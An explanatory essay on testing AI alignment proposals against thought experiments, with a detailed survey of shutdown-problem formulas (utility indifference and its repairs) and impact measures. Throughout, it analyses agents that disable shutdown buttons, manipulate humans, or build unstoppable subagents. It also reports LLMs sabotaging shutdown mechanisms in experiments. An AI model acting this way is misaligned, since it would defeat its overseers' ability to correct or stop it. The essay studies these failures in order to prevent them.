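# Testing alignment proposals against intuitive cases without overfitting to them

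## What it means to test a formal proposal on an intuitive case

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Some researchers write a *formal proposal*, a mathematical rule that should make a system behave safely. They then try the rule on small imaginary situations in which the right behaviour seems obvious. Each situation, together with the behaviour people want in it, is a *test case*. Philosophers have long tested definitions of knowledge and causation in much the same way. In both fields, when a rule gets every example right, it can be hard to tell whether the rule is sound or its author adjusted it until it matched the examples.

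*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described what has become a standard test case. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. According to the paper, a robot rewarded only for moving the box will probably knock the vase over.

To see how the test works, suppose the robot scores 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The straight path goes through the vase and takes 4 seconds, for a score of 6. The detour takes 6 seconds, for a score of 4. The robot chooses the straight path because it scores higher, and breaks the vase, when it should have taken the detour.

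The scoring rule in this example is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. The robot is an *agent*, a system that chooses between actions, and it chooses whichever action has the highest *expected utility*. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

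The sums above, which anyone can check, are the *derivation* of what the proposal would make the system do. The *verdict* is the judgement that the robot ought to go round the vase. It doesn't follow from the sums, and although nearly everybody shares it here, it could still be wrong (the vase might be plastic, or the box might hold a defibrillator). A derivation can also mislead if its model leaves out something important, but a critic can then point to the missing piece and redo the sum, whereas there is no such procedure for settling a disputed verdict.

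When derivation and verdict disagree, the test case is a *counterexample*, and the natural response is to *patch* the proposal, changing it to remove the counterexample. Here, subtracting 5 points for a broken vase gives the straight path a score of 1, against 4 for the detour. Now suppose there is a narrow gap beside the vase. Squeezing through takes 4 seconds and topples the vase three times in ten, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5, and the robot squeezes through. The derivation is as exact as before, but the verdict on whether the robot should do this is much less clear. A designer who prefers the cautious answer can raise the penalty from 5 to 7, which lowers the expected utility of squeezing through to 3.9, so the robot takes the detour. The designer's only reason for choosing 7 is that it gives the answer they prefer in this case.

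Amodei and colleagues raised a different worry about patches of this kind. The vase is only one of many things the robot might disrupt. It might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Researchers have therefore looked for impact measures, which are general penalties on changing the world, and these now have many test cases of their own.

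The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, compares a verdict on an imagined case to an attempted measurement. Someone tries to determine whether a statement about the case is true, and the result can be wrong. In mathematics a single proved counterexample refutes a theory, but a counterexample that rests on a verdict is only as reliable as that verdict. A community that permanently rejected every theory at the first reported counterexample would sooner or later reject a correct one. Taking more care has limited benefit because some errors come from mental shortcuts that all people share, so everyone who repeats the thought experiment repeats the error. Williamson reports that lay people's verdicts mostly match those of professional philosophers, which suggests that professional habit is not distorting the verdicts but is little evidence against mistakes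 that both groups share.

### The shutdown problem

Vases are cheap. A good deal of formal work concerns a test with higher stakes, whether people can switch a capable system off.

The difficulty follows from maximizing expected utility. Suppose an agent's task is worth 10 if it keeps running and 0 if somebody stops it, and its programmers will press a shutdown button with probability one half. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5. If disabling the button takes effort that lowers utility by 1, disabling it has an expected utility of 9. The agent therefore disables the button, though the calculation includes no fear of death or will to survive. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued that almost any utility function gives an agent this incentive. They called a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as correction, and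 they treated shutdown as a small-scale version of the corrigibility problem.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that the general argument needs more premises than it usually gets. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and a request to stop then changes how well continuing would serve those goals overall. That seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves the question of how to give an agent a goal like respect for people's wishes. A formal proposal is one attempt at an answer.

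The *shutdown problem*, then, is the problem of designing a capable agent that shuts down when told to and does not try to influence whether anyone tells it to. Soares and colleagues looked for a single utility function, U, that would do this. They assumed that the programmers already had two others: one for normal operation, which they wrote as U<sub>N</sub> and took to be a possibly flawed first attempt at stating the programmers' goals, and one that rewards shutting down. The combined function had to meet at least five *desiderata*, general properties that they wanted any solution to have:

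1. If someone presses the shutdown button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

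A *subagent* is another system that an agent builds or directs. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. If the agent stops on command but the machines keep running, the shutdown has failed, which is why the fourth item is on the list.

The list of desiderata rests on judgement, though it looks firmer than a set of verdicts on individual cases because each desideratum covers a whole class of them. The third, for example, forbids the agent to cause its shutdown button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues had a good reason for including it, since an agent that gained from being off and could not reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it. Thorstad starts from a later three-part formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which includes the same ban, and drops the ban. On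 Thorstad's view, an agent whose actions are about to lead to catastrophe may do nothing wrong by encouraging people to shut it down. Both verdicts are plausible, but they concern different situations that the third desideratum, as written, treats alike.

Soares and colleagues acknowledged a similar doubt about the first item, because it is hard to say what counts as shutting down for an agent halfway through putting up a building. Halting all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down the unfinished structure would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. They concluded that it was somewhat unclear exactly which behaviours a solution should reward, so the target was partly undefined when the search for a formula began.

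### Why researchers use imagined cases

When researchers made these early proposals, the systems they worried about did not exist. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote that most alignment work could not begin without working designs for smarter-than-human systems. Researchers could still study small models, and Soares and Fallenstein described the shutdown problem as a toy problem whose lessons might generalise. They also argued that even when testing became possible, the stakes would be too high to rely on good behaviour in tests and a gut feeling that it would continue. Designers would need a formal account of why a system should behave well outside the tests.

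Some failures also leave no chance to correct the design, because the system escapes human control altogether. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the core difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Designers can safely observe a system only in situations where it could not do catastrophic damage, and they have to infer from these what it would do in situations where it could. Carlsmith does not think such inferences are hopeless. People are rightly confident that a close friend would not kill them given the chance, even though they have never tested this, and engineers landed people on the Moon.

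Imagined cases are limited because they contain only what somebody thought to put in them. Soares and Fallenstein describe an evolutionary search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that design, and a thought experiment by the same engineers would presumably have missed it too. Amodei and colleagues argued that extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents can make discussion speculative and imprecise, and preferred to focus on practical problems in existing machine learning. *Anchor Weights for ML*, a post on predicting the behaviour of future AI systems, gives thought experiments a rough weight of 2, against 4 for evidence from current machine learning.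 These weights are one forecaster's rule of thumb, but their ordering is hard to dispute where current evidence exists.

By 2026, researchers could test shutdown on real systems. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models. Several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. In an experiment like this, researchers can observe what a system does instead of having to work it out, but they still have to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. The frightening case also remains untested, since, as Thorstad points out, the models were solving maths problems with no significant harm at stake.

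So researchers keep looking for counterexamples while they run experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends stress tests in which a well-resourced team searches for cases where an alignment proposal fails, and counts an unsuccessful search as "some evidence" that the proposal is robust. The strength of that evidence depends on how the proposal came to pass the tests.

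### Fitting a curve, fitting a rule

Statisticians and scientists call a version of this problem *overfitting*, which means matching known data, errors included, so closely that predictions about new data get worse.

Suppose that two quantities are in fact equal, so that the true relation is y = x. A scientist who does not know this measures y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and reads 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The last reading is an error. Exactly one curve of the fourth degree or lower (here a quartic) passes through all five points:

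y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)/24

The long term equals 0 at the first four points and 1 at the fifth, so all it does is make the fit reproduce the mistake. The obvious alternative is the least-squares line, y = 1.2x − 0.4, which is the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors.

| x | True value | Reading | Quartic | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
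| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 6 | none yet | 11 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 7 | none yet | 22 | 8.0 |

The quartic fits all five known readings exactly but predicts new ones very badly. The line misses four of the five, and the bad reading has tilted it, but on new data it stays within 1 of the true values.

Suppose the scientist takes a sixth reading, 6 at x = 6, and this one is correct. The quartic misses it, but a fifth-degree curve passes through all six points and predicts −8 at x = 7. The refitted line predicts about 7.5. The line also helps locate the bad reading, which curves that pass through every point cannot do. Its largest miss, about 0.7, is now at the bad reading, and the next largest is about 0.4. With only five readings, the line missed by the same amount at x = 4 and x = 5, so the misses did not show which reading to distrust.

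The quartic has five coefficients that the scientist can set independently, and the line has two. These independent choices are a theory's *degrees of freedom*. Williamson argues that a theory with enough of them will fit any error in the data, so no reading stands out as suspicious. He warns against taking the count too literally, because a wave with only three adjustable numbers can pass through all sorts of data if its peaks are close enough together. A theory's flexibility is better judged by how easily it could have fitted whatever data came along.

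When we test a formal proposal, the proposal corresponds to the curve and the verdicts correspond to the readings. A mistaken verdict is like the reading of 6 at x = 5. The degrees of freedom are whatever the proposal's author can adjust, such as the size of a penalty, the definition of "broken", or an exception for an awkward case. Raising the vase penalty from 5 to 7 used one of them. A *fresh case* is a test case that played no part in the design, like the reading at x = 6. If Thorstad is right about agents that ask for their own shutdown, then a proposal that satisfies the third desideratum exactly has been fitted to a mistaken verdict, and it will keep an agent from raising an alarm in some situation nobody has yet described.

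The comparison is weaker in one important respect. A scientist can accept a data point that lies off the line. When an alignment proposal misses a verdict, the verdict itself may be mistaken, or the rule may have a real hole, and an agent that maximises a utility function will tend to find such holes, much as the search program found its radio. Williamson's advice to accept a looser fit in exchange for a simpler theory is therefore harder to follow here, and researchers have some reason to patch every counterexample. Building a theory around known data is also not wrong in itself. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) suggests that the practice is defective only when nothing in the method guards against overfitting. If a proposal agrees with every verdict its author knew about, it matters whether anything in the way it was built could have prevented that agreement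 if the proposal were wrong.

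## Utility indifference: a shutdown rule and its series of repairs

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the first formula for the shutdown problem in 2010. He suggested a utility function that gives shutting down and carrying on exactly the same value, an idea he called *utility indifference*. An agent with this function would gain nothing by guarding its shutdown button or pressing it.

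Getting a formula to do this was surprisingly hard. Researchers have written one version after another, and most have failed in small imagined cases. A repair can come from an explanation of why the old formula failed, or it can fix only the case somebody happened to find. An explanation is worth more because it also covers cases nobody has thought of yet.

### Setting the price of shutdown

Soares and colleagues worked with a model in three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees what they did and takes a final action. The simplest rule scores the agent by U<sub>N</sub> if the button is not pressed and by U<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down, if it is. Suppose U<sub>S</sub> gives an amount *c*, which the designer has to choose, for shutting down and less for anything else.

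In the earlier example, running normally was worth 10 and shutting down 0, and the agent disabled its button for an expected utility of 9. Suppose shutting down is worth *c* instead. With an even chance of a press, leaving the button alone gives 5 + *c*/2, so disabling it is better whenever *c* is below 8. Ensuring a press gives *c*, which is better than leaving the button alone whenever *c* is above 10. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general. If an action carries a utility penalty but makes a press less likely, the agent will choose it when *c* is low enough (Theorem 1). If the action makes a press more likely, the agent will choose it when *c* is high enough (Theorem 2). The safe range in this example runs from 8 to 10, and it shrinks towards 10 as the utility penalty for disabling the button approaches zero.

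Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the same trade-off in a toy car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button that means "stop making petrol cars", after which each petrol car counts as −2. The agent can also give up a tenth of its output to lobby for a later or an earlier press. Holtman tried seven values for an electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the value was below 2 and for an earlier one when it was above 2. It didn't lobby when the value was exactly 2.

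A designer who knows the value of running normally can set *c* to match it, but that value changes with the agent's circumstances. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more by running, so it has a reason to keep the button from being pressed, whereas an agent whose prospects have worsened has a reason to get it pressed.

### The correction term

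The obvious repair is to have the agent recalculate the balance as it goes, and Soares and colleagues adapted a technique of Armstrong's to do this. Write *v*<sub>N</sub>(*a*) for the expected value of U<sub>N</sub> after a first action *a*, given that there is no press, and *v*<sub>S</sub>(*a*) for the expected value of U<sub>S</sub>, given that there is one. After a press, the agent's score is U<sub>S</sub> plus a correction *f*(*a*), chosen to make the two outcomes equally good:

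*v*<sub>N</sub>(*a*) = *v*<sub>S</sub>(*a*) + *f*(*a*), so *f*(*a*) = *v*<sub>N</sub>(*a*) − *v*<sub>S</sub>(*a*)

If *p* is the probability of a press after action *a*, then the agent's expected utility is

(1 − *p*) × *v*<sub>N</sub>(*a*) + *p* × [*v*<sub>S</sub>(*a*) + *v*<sub>N</sub>(*a*) − *v*<sub>S</sub>(*a*)] = *v*<sub>N</sub>(*a*)

The probability *p* no longer appears. After a press, *f* is a fixed amount that the final action can't change, so the agent does what U<sub>S</sub> rewards and shuts down (Theorem 3). Before a press, it will not accept any loss in *v*<sub>N</sub> just to make a press more or less likely (Theorem 4). It acts exactly like a U<sub>N</sub> maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

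This looks like a solution, or most of one. Soares and colleagues then worked out two more consequences of their own formula.

The first concerns the construction project from their discussion of subagents. Suppose software that lets the heavy machinery stop on command takes slightly longer to write, so *v*<sub>N</sub> is 9.99 with stoppable machinery and 10 without. Suppose also that it is a disaster if the machinery keeps running after a press, so *v*<sub>S</sub> is −1,000 instead of 0. After a press, the agent with stoppable machinery scores 0 + (9.99 − 0) = 9.99, and the agent with unstoppable machinery scores −1,000 + (10 + 1,000) = 10. The correction cancels the entire loss from the disaster, so the agent builds the unstoppable machinery to gain 0.01. By Theorem 6, it makes the same choice however small the gain and however large the disaster.

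The cancellation that removed *p* also causes this failure, so changing the numbers won't help. Soares and colleagues traced it to a tension among their desiderata. An agent that acts exactly like a U<sub>N</sub> maximiser until the button is pressed can't also devote resources to keeping itself stoppable. They couldn't say how much it should devote. Letting it do whatever it takes would also be wrong, because it might then use huge resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

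The other failure needs only a coin. Under U<sub>N</sub> the agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. As the agent's expected utility always equals *v*<sub>N</sub>, we only have to work out *v*<sub>N</sub> for each option:

- If it watches, the absence of a press says nothing about the coin, so *v*<sub>N</sub> = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
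- If it builds the arm, there is no press only when the coin lands heads, so *v*<sub>N</sub> = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent then shuts down with a correction that makes up for the win it didn't have. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. The agent will also remove an existing arm that presses the button on heads. If an agent expects its programmers to shut it down after an event that is very good news under U<sub>N</sub>, it has a reason to change the programmers. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that somebody else presses the button.

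Nobody thinks the agent should build the arm. People could find this failure with the intuitions about shutdown they already had, once they noticed that *v*<sub>N</sub> is an expectation given no press, and that the agent can change what it can infer about the coin from there being no press.

Later authors found more problems in the same algebra. Holtman pointed out that if the agent can predict a press with certainty, "no press" has probability zero and *v*<sub>N</sub> is undefined, much like a division by zero. This happened routinely in the car factory because the agent there predicts perfectly. When Holtman had the simulator use zero for the undefined value, the lobbying returned.

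Small incentives can also sway an indifferent agent. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, noted that a system might find some slight benefit in reusing the parts of its shutdown button for another purpose, and that if it is exactly indifferent, its choice will often be undefined. In Holtman's simulations with a later correction term, the agent neither disabled nor pressed the button when doing so lowered that step's car production by 1%, but it did one or the other when doing so raised production by 1%. Designers therefore have to make sure that interfering with the button always lowers the agent's utility.

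### Fixed weights and stable actions

*Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained alignment ideas, describes several other formulas and the case that broke each one. Armstrong's original version adds an offset to U<sub>S</sub>, equal to the best expected value available under U<sub>N</sub> minus the best available under U<sub>S</sub>. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found that this has the machinery problem. Anything that ruins a future shutdown lowers the best value available under U<sub>S</sub>, so the offset rises to compensate, and a self-modifying agent would not bother to keep its shutdown function. The article advises suspicion of any minus sign in front of a utility function, and a quite different proposal, discussed in a later section, ran into the same trouble. Soares and colleagues wrote that a later version of Armstrong's avoids the machinery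 problem, though its agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

One way to get rid of the minus sign is to give the two utility functions fixed weights, whatever the real probability of a press:

0.75 × E[U<sub>N</sub> | *a*, no press] + 0.25 × E[U<sub>S</sub> | *a*, press]

The agent now acts as if the probability of a press were always 25%, so it has no reason to change the actual probability. It also counts a disaster after a press as a loss, which addresses the problem with the machinery.

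Then an asteroid approaches Earth, with a 99% chance of hitting. Under U<sub>N</sub>, a miss is worth 100 and a hit 0, and shutting down is worth 0 either way. If the agent does nothing, its score is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If it takes control of the button and commits to pressing it exactly when the asteroid hits, then "no press" guarantees a miss, and the score is 0.75 × 100 = 75. The agent behaves as though it had cut the risk to Earth from 99% to 25%, even though it has done nothing about the asteroid. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

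Removing the minus sign did address the cause of the machinery failure, so Arbital's term for the fixed weight, an "ad-hoc hack", is a little harsh. But the formula still used expectations conditional on whether the button was pressed, which had caused the coin failure, so that failure recurred on a larger scale. Testing the new formula on the coin case would have shown this without the asteroid case.

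Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that uses the real probability of a press again. The agent looks for a *stable* action, one that is best when the probability of a press is held at the value that action would actually produce. In its simpler form, this rule seems to fail on the asteroid case too. Suppose the agent starts from a 10% chance of a press and counts a hit as bad whether or not it shuts down. Pressing exactly when the asteroid hits then seems to cut the risk to 10%. But that plan makes a press 99% likely, and at 99% the opposite plan, pressing exactly when the asteroid misses, seems to cut the risk to 1%. The opposite plan makes a press 1% likely, so the first plan looks best again, and no action is stable.

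### Cutting the link to the button

Soares and colleagues had already suggested that the coin failure might come from conditional reasoning, and that some form of counterfactual reasoning could fix it. Olah and Taylor's full proposal used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* operator for this. If the agent observes that nobody pressed the button, it can draw conclusions about the coin. With *do*(no press), it instead imagines that something from outside has set the button to "not pressed", so it can't infer anything about the coin.

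Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, showed how to get the same effect without the operator. In this version, a hidden mechanism very rarely jams the button and equally rarely pushes it down. The agent scores points under U<sub>N</sub> only in worlds where the button has jammed, and under U<sub>S</sub> only in worlds where the mechanism has pushed it. In those worlds, pressing doesn't change the button's position, so the agent has no reason to press it or to stop others from pressing it. The agent does have a reason to keep its options open until it sees where the button ends up.

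The table below shows the results of applying three of these rules to the two older cases. Shutting down properly is worth 0, and the causal rule weights the two utility functions equally.

| Rule | Watch the coin | Build the arm | Stoppable machinery | Unstoppable machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction term | 5 | 10 | 9.99 | 10 |
| Fixed weights (0.75 and 0.25) | 3.75 | 7.5 | 7.4925 | −242.5 |
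| Causal version | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.995 | −495 |

The causal version is the only one that gets both cases right, if we count the tie over the coin as a success. The tie would break against building the arm if building it used any resources. The causal version is also the clearest example so far of a repair that followed from a diagnosis, because it replaces the step in the reasoning that made the arm attractive.

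It still failed, in ways that Taylor derived from the formula. One is that the agent makes bad bets. Suppose people will push the button with probability one half, and someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if they push the button and it stays up. In the jammed worlds the ticket pays out half the time, so the agent would pay 0.4 for it, but in the real world the button nearly always works, so the ticket is nearly worthless.

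The other problem is worse. Suppose that if people push the button and it doesn't go down, they will try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. This would rarely happen, because the button rarely jams. But the agent scores points under U<sub>N</sub> only in worlds where the button jams, so it has a strong reason to make sure in advance that people won't resist, for instance by manipulating them. Taylor traced both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all of the likely worlds. It therefore acts on strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people want, a link the repair was meant to cut.

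Some simpler systems do pass a version of the shutdown test. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, is *interruptible*, meaning that repeated interruptions don't teach it to avoid being interrupted. A Q-learner values each state by the best next state it could reach, so it never learns to expect an interruption. Arbital's article points out that this is a kind of blindness, which an agent that understood what an off switch does would be unlikely to share. A designer who checked only whether the system allowed interruptions would still pass the Q-learner. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds only for particular algorithms and only in the limit of long learning.

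### What the formulas need in order to work

By 2023 there were plenty of cases but little agreement on what a success would be. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put the earlier proposals into a single causal model and defined a target, which they called *shutdown instructability*. It has three parts:

- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down.
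- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on would be worse for them in expectation than shutting down.
- *Caution*: shutting down never leaves the human below a neutral level of expected utility. This stops an agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

They proved that any agent with all three properties has a non-negative expected utility for the human. Then they asked what has to be true for each indifference formula to produce such an agent.

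The proof for the correction term needs four assumptions. Every first action that is best for the normal goal, given no shutdown request, must leave the human vigilant, and it must also leave the agent some way to obey later. Every instruction must have a probability above zero whatever the agent does, which rules out Holtman's division by zero. Caution must hold for every policy the agent could follow. Even with these assumptions, the proof establishes only a weaker form of obedience, which covers requests that actually occur but not those that might have occurred.

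The causal version needs weaker assumptions to give the full property. It is enough that some obedient policy exists, and that the policies the formula ranks highest keep the human vigilant and are cautious once the penalty for disobedience is large enough. Under these conditions, the agent also avoids building subagents that won't shut down.

Both proofs rely heavily on the assumption about vigilance, and Carey and Everitt gave an example in which it fails. A human is equally likely to want the system on or off and, if left alone, requests shutdown exactly when they want it. The system can get a little extra reward by manipulating the human, who may then fail to request shutdown when they want it. Under both formulas, the system manipulates the human and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given 0. Both formulas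 make the system indifferent to which instruction it gets, so it has no motive to influence the instruction, or to avoid influencing it while pursuing something else.

Carey and Everitt also proposed an algorithm that does guarantee shutdown instructability. It maximises reward subject to the three conditions that define shutdown instructability, so the proof is immediate, and the rule fits the test perfectly because it contains the test. They acknowledged that vigilance and caution both refer to what the human really values, and that anyone who could write that down could tell the system to maximise it directly.

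Very few of the failures so far depended on a disputed verdict. The exception is how much an agent should give up to keep its machinery stoppable, where Soares and colleagues had no verdict. Everybody agrees about the arm, the asteroid, the bombs and the manipulated human. In each of these cases the formula already implied the bad behaviour, but nobody had done the calculation. The formulas had been checked against too few verdicts, like a curve fitted to accurate readings that are too few.

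### Later attempts

Holtman tried to satisfy all the desiderata. The new correction term, calculated when the button is pressed, compares what a pure U<sub>N</sub> agent and a pure U<sub>S</sub> agent could each achieve from the current state of the world. Holtman simulated a choice between a normal output of 10 cars and a gamble that yields 20 or none, with an arm that presses the button after a loss. Earlier correction terms used what the last action had been expected to achieve, one step before the press. This made the arm attractive, and the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. With the new term, the agent's choice depended only on the odds, and it refused at 40% and accepted at 60%.

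The new term still gave the agent no reason to preserve equipment that it would need only after the button was pressed. In one simulation, the agent would not give up a single car to preserve its ability to make electric cars. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent that maximized only U<sub>S</sub> could not reach a score of 5. With the penalty, the agent preserved the equipment, and when it built a second assembly line, it chose one that could stop.

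Both numbers are adjustable, and the repair covers only what U<sub>S</sub> counts. Holtman acknowledged that it would miss a subagent that makes petrol engines, because U<sub>S</sub> counts only finished cars. Soares and colleagues had warned against penalties in general, because an agent with a penalty for deception still has the motive to deceive and will search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

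Holtman found another failure by dropping the proof's assumption that nothing in the agent's surroundings can detect which reward function it is running. The correction term still subtracts what a pure U<sub>S</sub> agent could achieve, so the agent can raise its score by building a device that would sabotage a pure U<sub>S</sub> agent but not itself. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for the shutdown button to be pressed early so that it would receive the higher score sooner.

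Holtman offered two repairs. The first was to shield the agent's computer and surround it with noise generators so that no device could read the reward function. This removes the known case, but Holtman found it unsatisfying. The second changed the calculation so that the imagined agent is physically identical to the real one, leaving no difference for a device to detect. This removes the cause of the problem and let Holtman prove the result with fewer assumptions.

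The researcher John Wentworth complained of "repeatedly slapping on not-very-generalizable-looking patches". He expected that without the penalty, Holtman's agent would prefer to build successors that ignore the button. A defender replied that the agent in the simulation was indifferent between successors that ignore the button and successors that can be stopped, and offered to compute any case Wentworth described. Both seem to be right, but they had different kinds of successor in mind. In Holtman's simulation, the parent agent sends the stop signal. It never sends one in the imagined future without a shutdown, so it loses no value there by building a stoppable successor. Wentworth described a successor that responds to the button directly. That successor would switch to less valuable cars even in the imagined future, so the agent would rather build one that ignores the button.

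*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) returns to the causal idea. Its agent has two internal components. One maximises U<sub>N</sub> on the assumption of *do*(no press) and the other maximises U<sub>S</sub> on the assumption of *do*(press). Each can veto any action, and the agent then takes some default action instead. Each component is certain that the button will be in the state it assumes, so it readily agrees to give the other full control if the button is in the opposite state. The U<sub>S</sub> component would veto the creation of unstoppable subagents.

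Readers soon pointed out an old problem: the agent would still bet that the button has nothing to do with the person pressing it. Wentworth suggested adding a component with accurate beliefs to correct the odds, but could not say whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button. Another reader asked about an investment that costs 1 now and returns 10 in every later step. A component that is certain of shutdown at the next step would count only the cost and veto the investment. Wentworth correctly answered that this depends on how U<sub>S</sub> treats the cost, but that gives the designer one more thing to adjust.

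Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs a new reward without subtracting anything. The agent can refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts for that action *if it were to refuse*, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, passing a tile where it may receive a shutdown request, or make a detour to disable such requests. Going straight is worth 10 if the robot refuses and 5 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the new rewards are 10 for going straight and refusing, 10.1 for going straight and accepting, and at most 9.1 for the detour, so the robot goes straight and accepts. Hudson proved that this works for any goal that doesn't itself include the agent's keeping that goal, with no loss of performance before a request arrives.

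This repair also rests on a diagnosis. If an agent loses nothing by refusing shutdown, any other way of avoiding it is wasted effort, including ways that no designer has listed. The reward then removes the reason to refuse. The repair also handles the coin, because an agent that assumes it would refuse the arm's request expects 5 whether or not it builds the arm. The basic version does not handle the machinery, because an agent still gains by saving 0.01 with unstoppable software, so Hudson needs an extension. The old difficulty with ties remains, because the rule does not discourage an agent from preventing requests when it loses nothing by doing so.

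Other recent work abandons the attempt to balance two utilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, with shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata across a class of environments in which the agent can tamper with its own reward. It instead ranks five utilities, with deference to the human at the top and the task at the bottom, and weights them so that higher-ranked ones take priority. In the simplest setting, the deference utility gives the agent +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for going ahead without it or switching itself off. Because the rule directly rewards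 the wanted behaviour, it is unsurprising that the agent shows it in the proof.

Proofs of this kind are only as good as the desiderata they start from. In later work, Holtman found an agent that provably satisfies the entire 2015 list and a sixth requirement about preserving the equipment needed for shutdown, but is still less corrigible than one would like. A reader of Arbital's article made the more basic objection that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking intellectual humility. People study corrigibility, the reader argued, because they want an agent with some of that humility, one that allows that its goals may be wrong.

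## Impact measures: rules built from a growing list of cases

Utility indifference deals only with a shutdown button, so it doesn't stop the robot from breaking the vase in its path. *Impact measures* penalise changes to the world in general, in the hope that an agent that changes little will also do little damage to what people value, even if nobody has written those values down.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a second reason to want an impact measure. Designers often get a reward wrong, then correct it after watching what the system does. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, they can fix the reward in time, but if it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. An agent that avoids large effects lets its designers fix their mistakes.

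The two best-known impact measures date from 2018 and 2019. Their designers added nearly every part of the formulas to handle a small case in which a simpler version had failed.

### Three choices

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into parts that a designer can choose separately. At every step the agent receives

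task reward − *β* × *d*(*s*; *b*)

Here *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, and *b* is the *baseline*, the state *s* is compared with. The function *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *b*, and the weight *β* sets how heavily that deviation is penalized.

Their own measure of deviation is called *relative reachability*. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be 1 if the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, and 0 if it can't. With |*S*| for the number of states, the measure is

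*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

This is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now. Suppose a robot can stand in either of two positions and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes four states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken, so the penalty is 2/4 times the weight. Moving to the other position adds no penalty, because the robot can move back. In a discounted version of the formula, *R* shrinks with each step needed to reach a state, so even reversible changes incur a small penalty.

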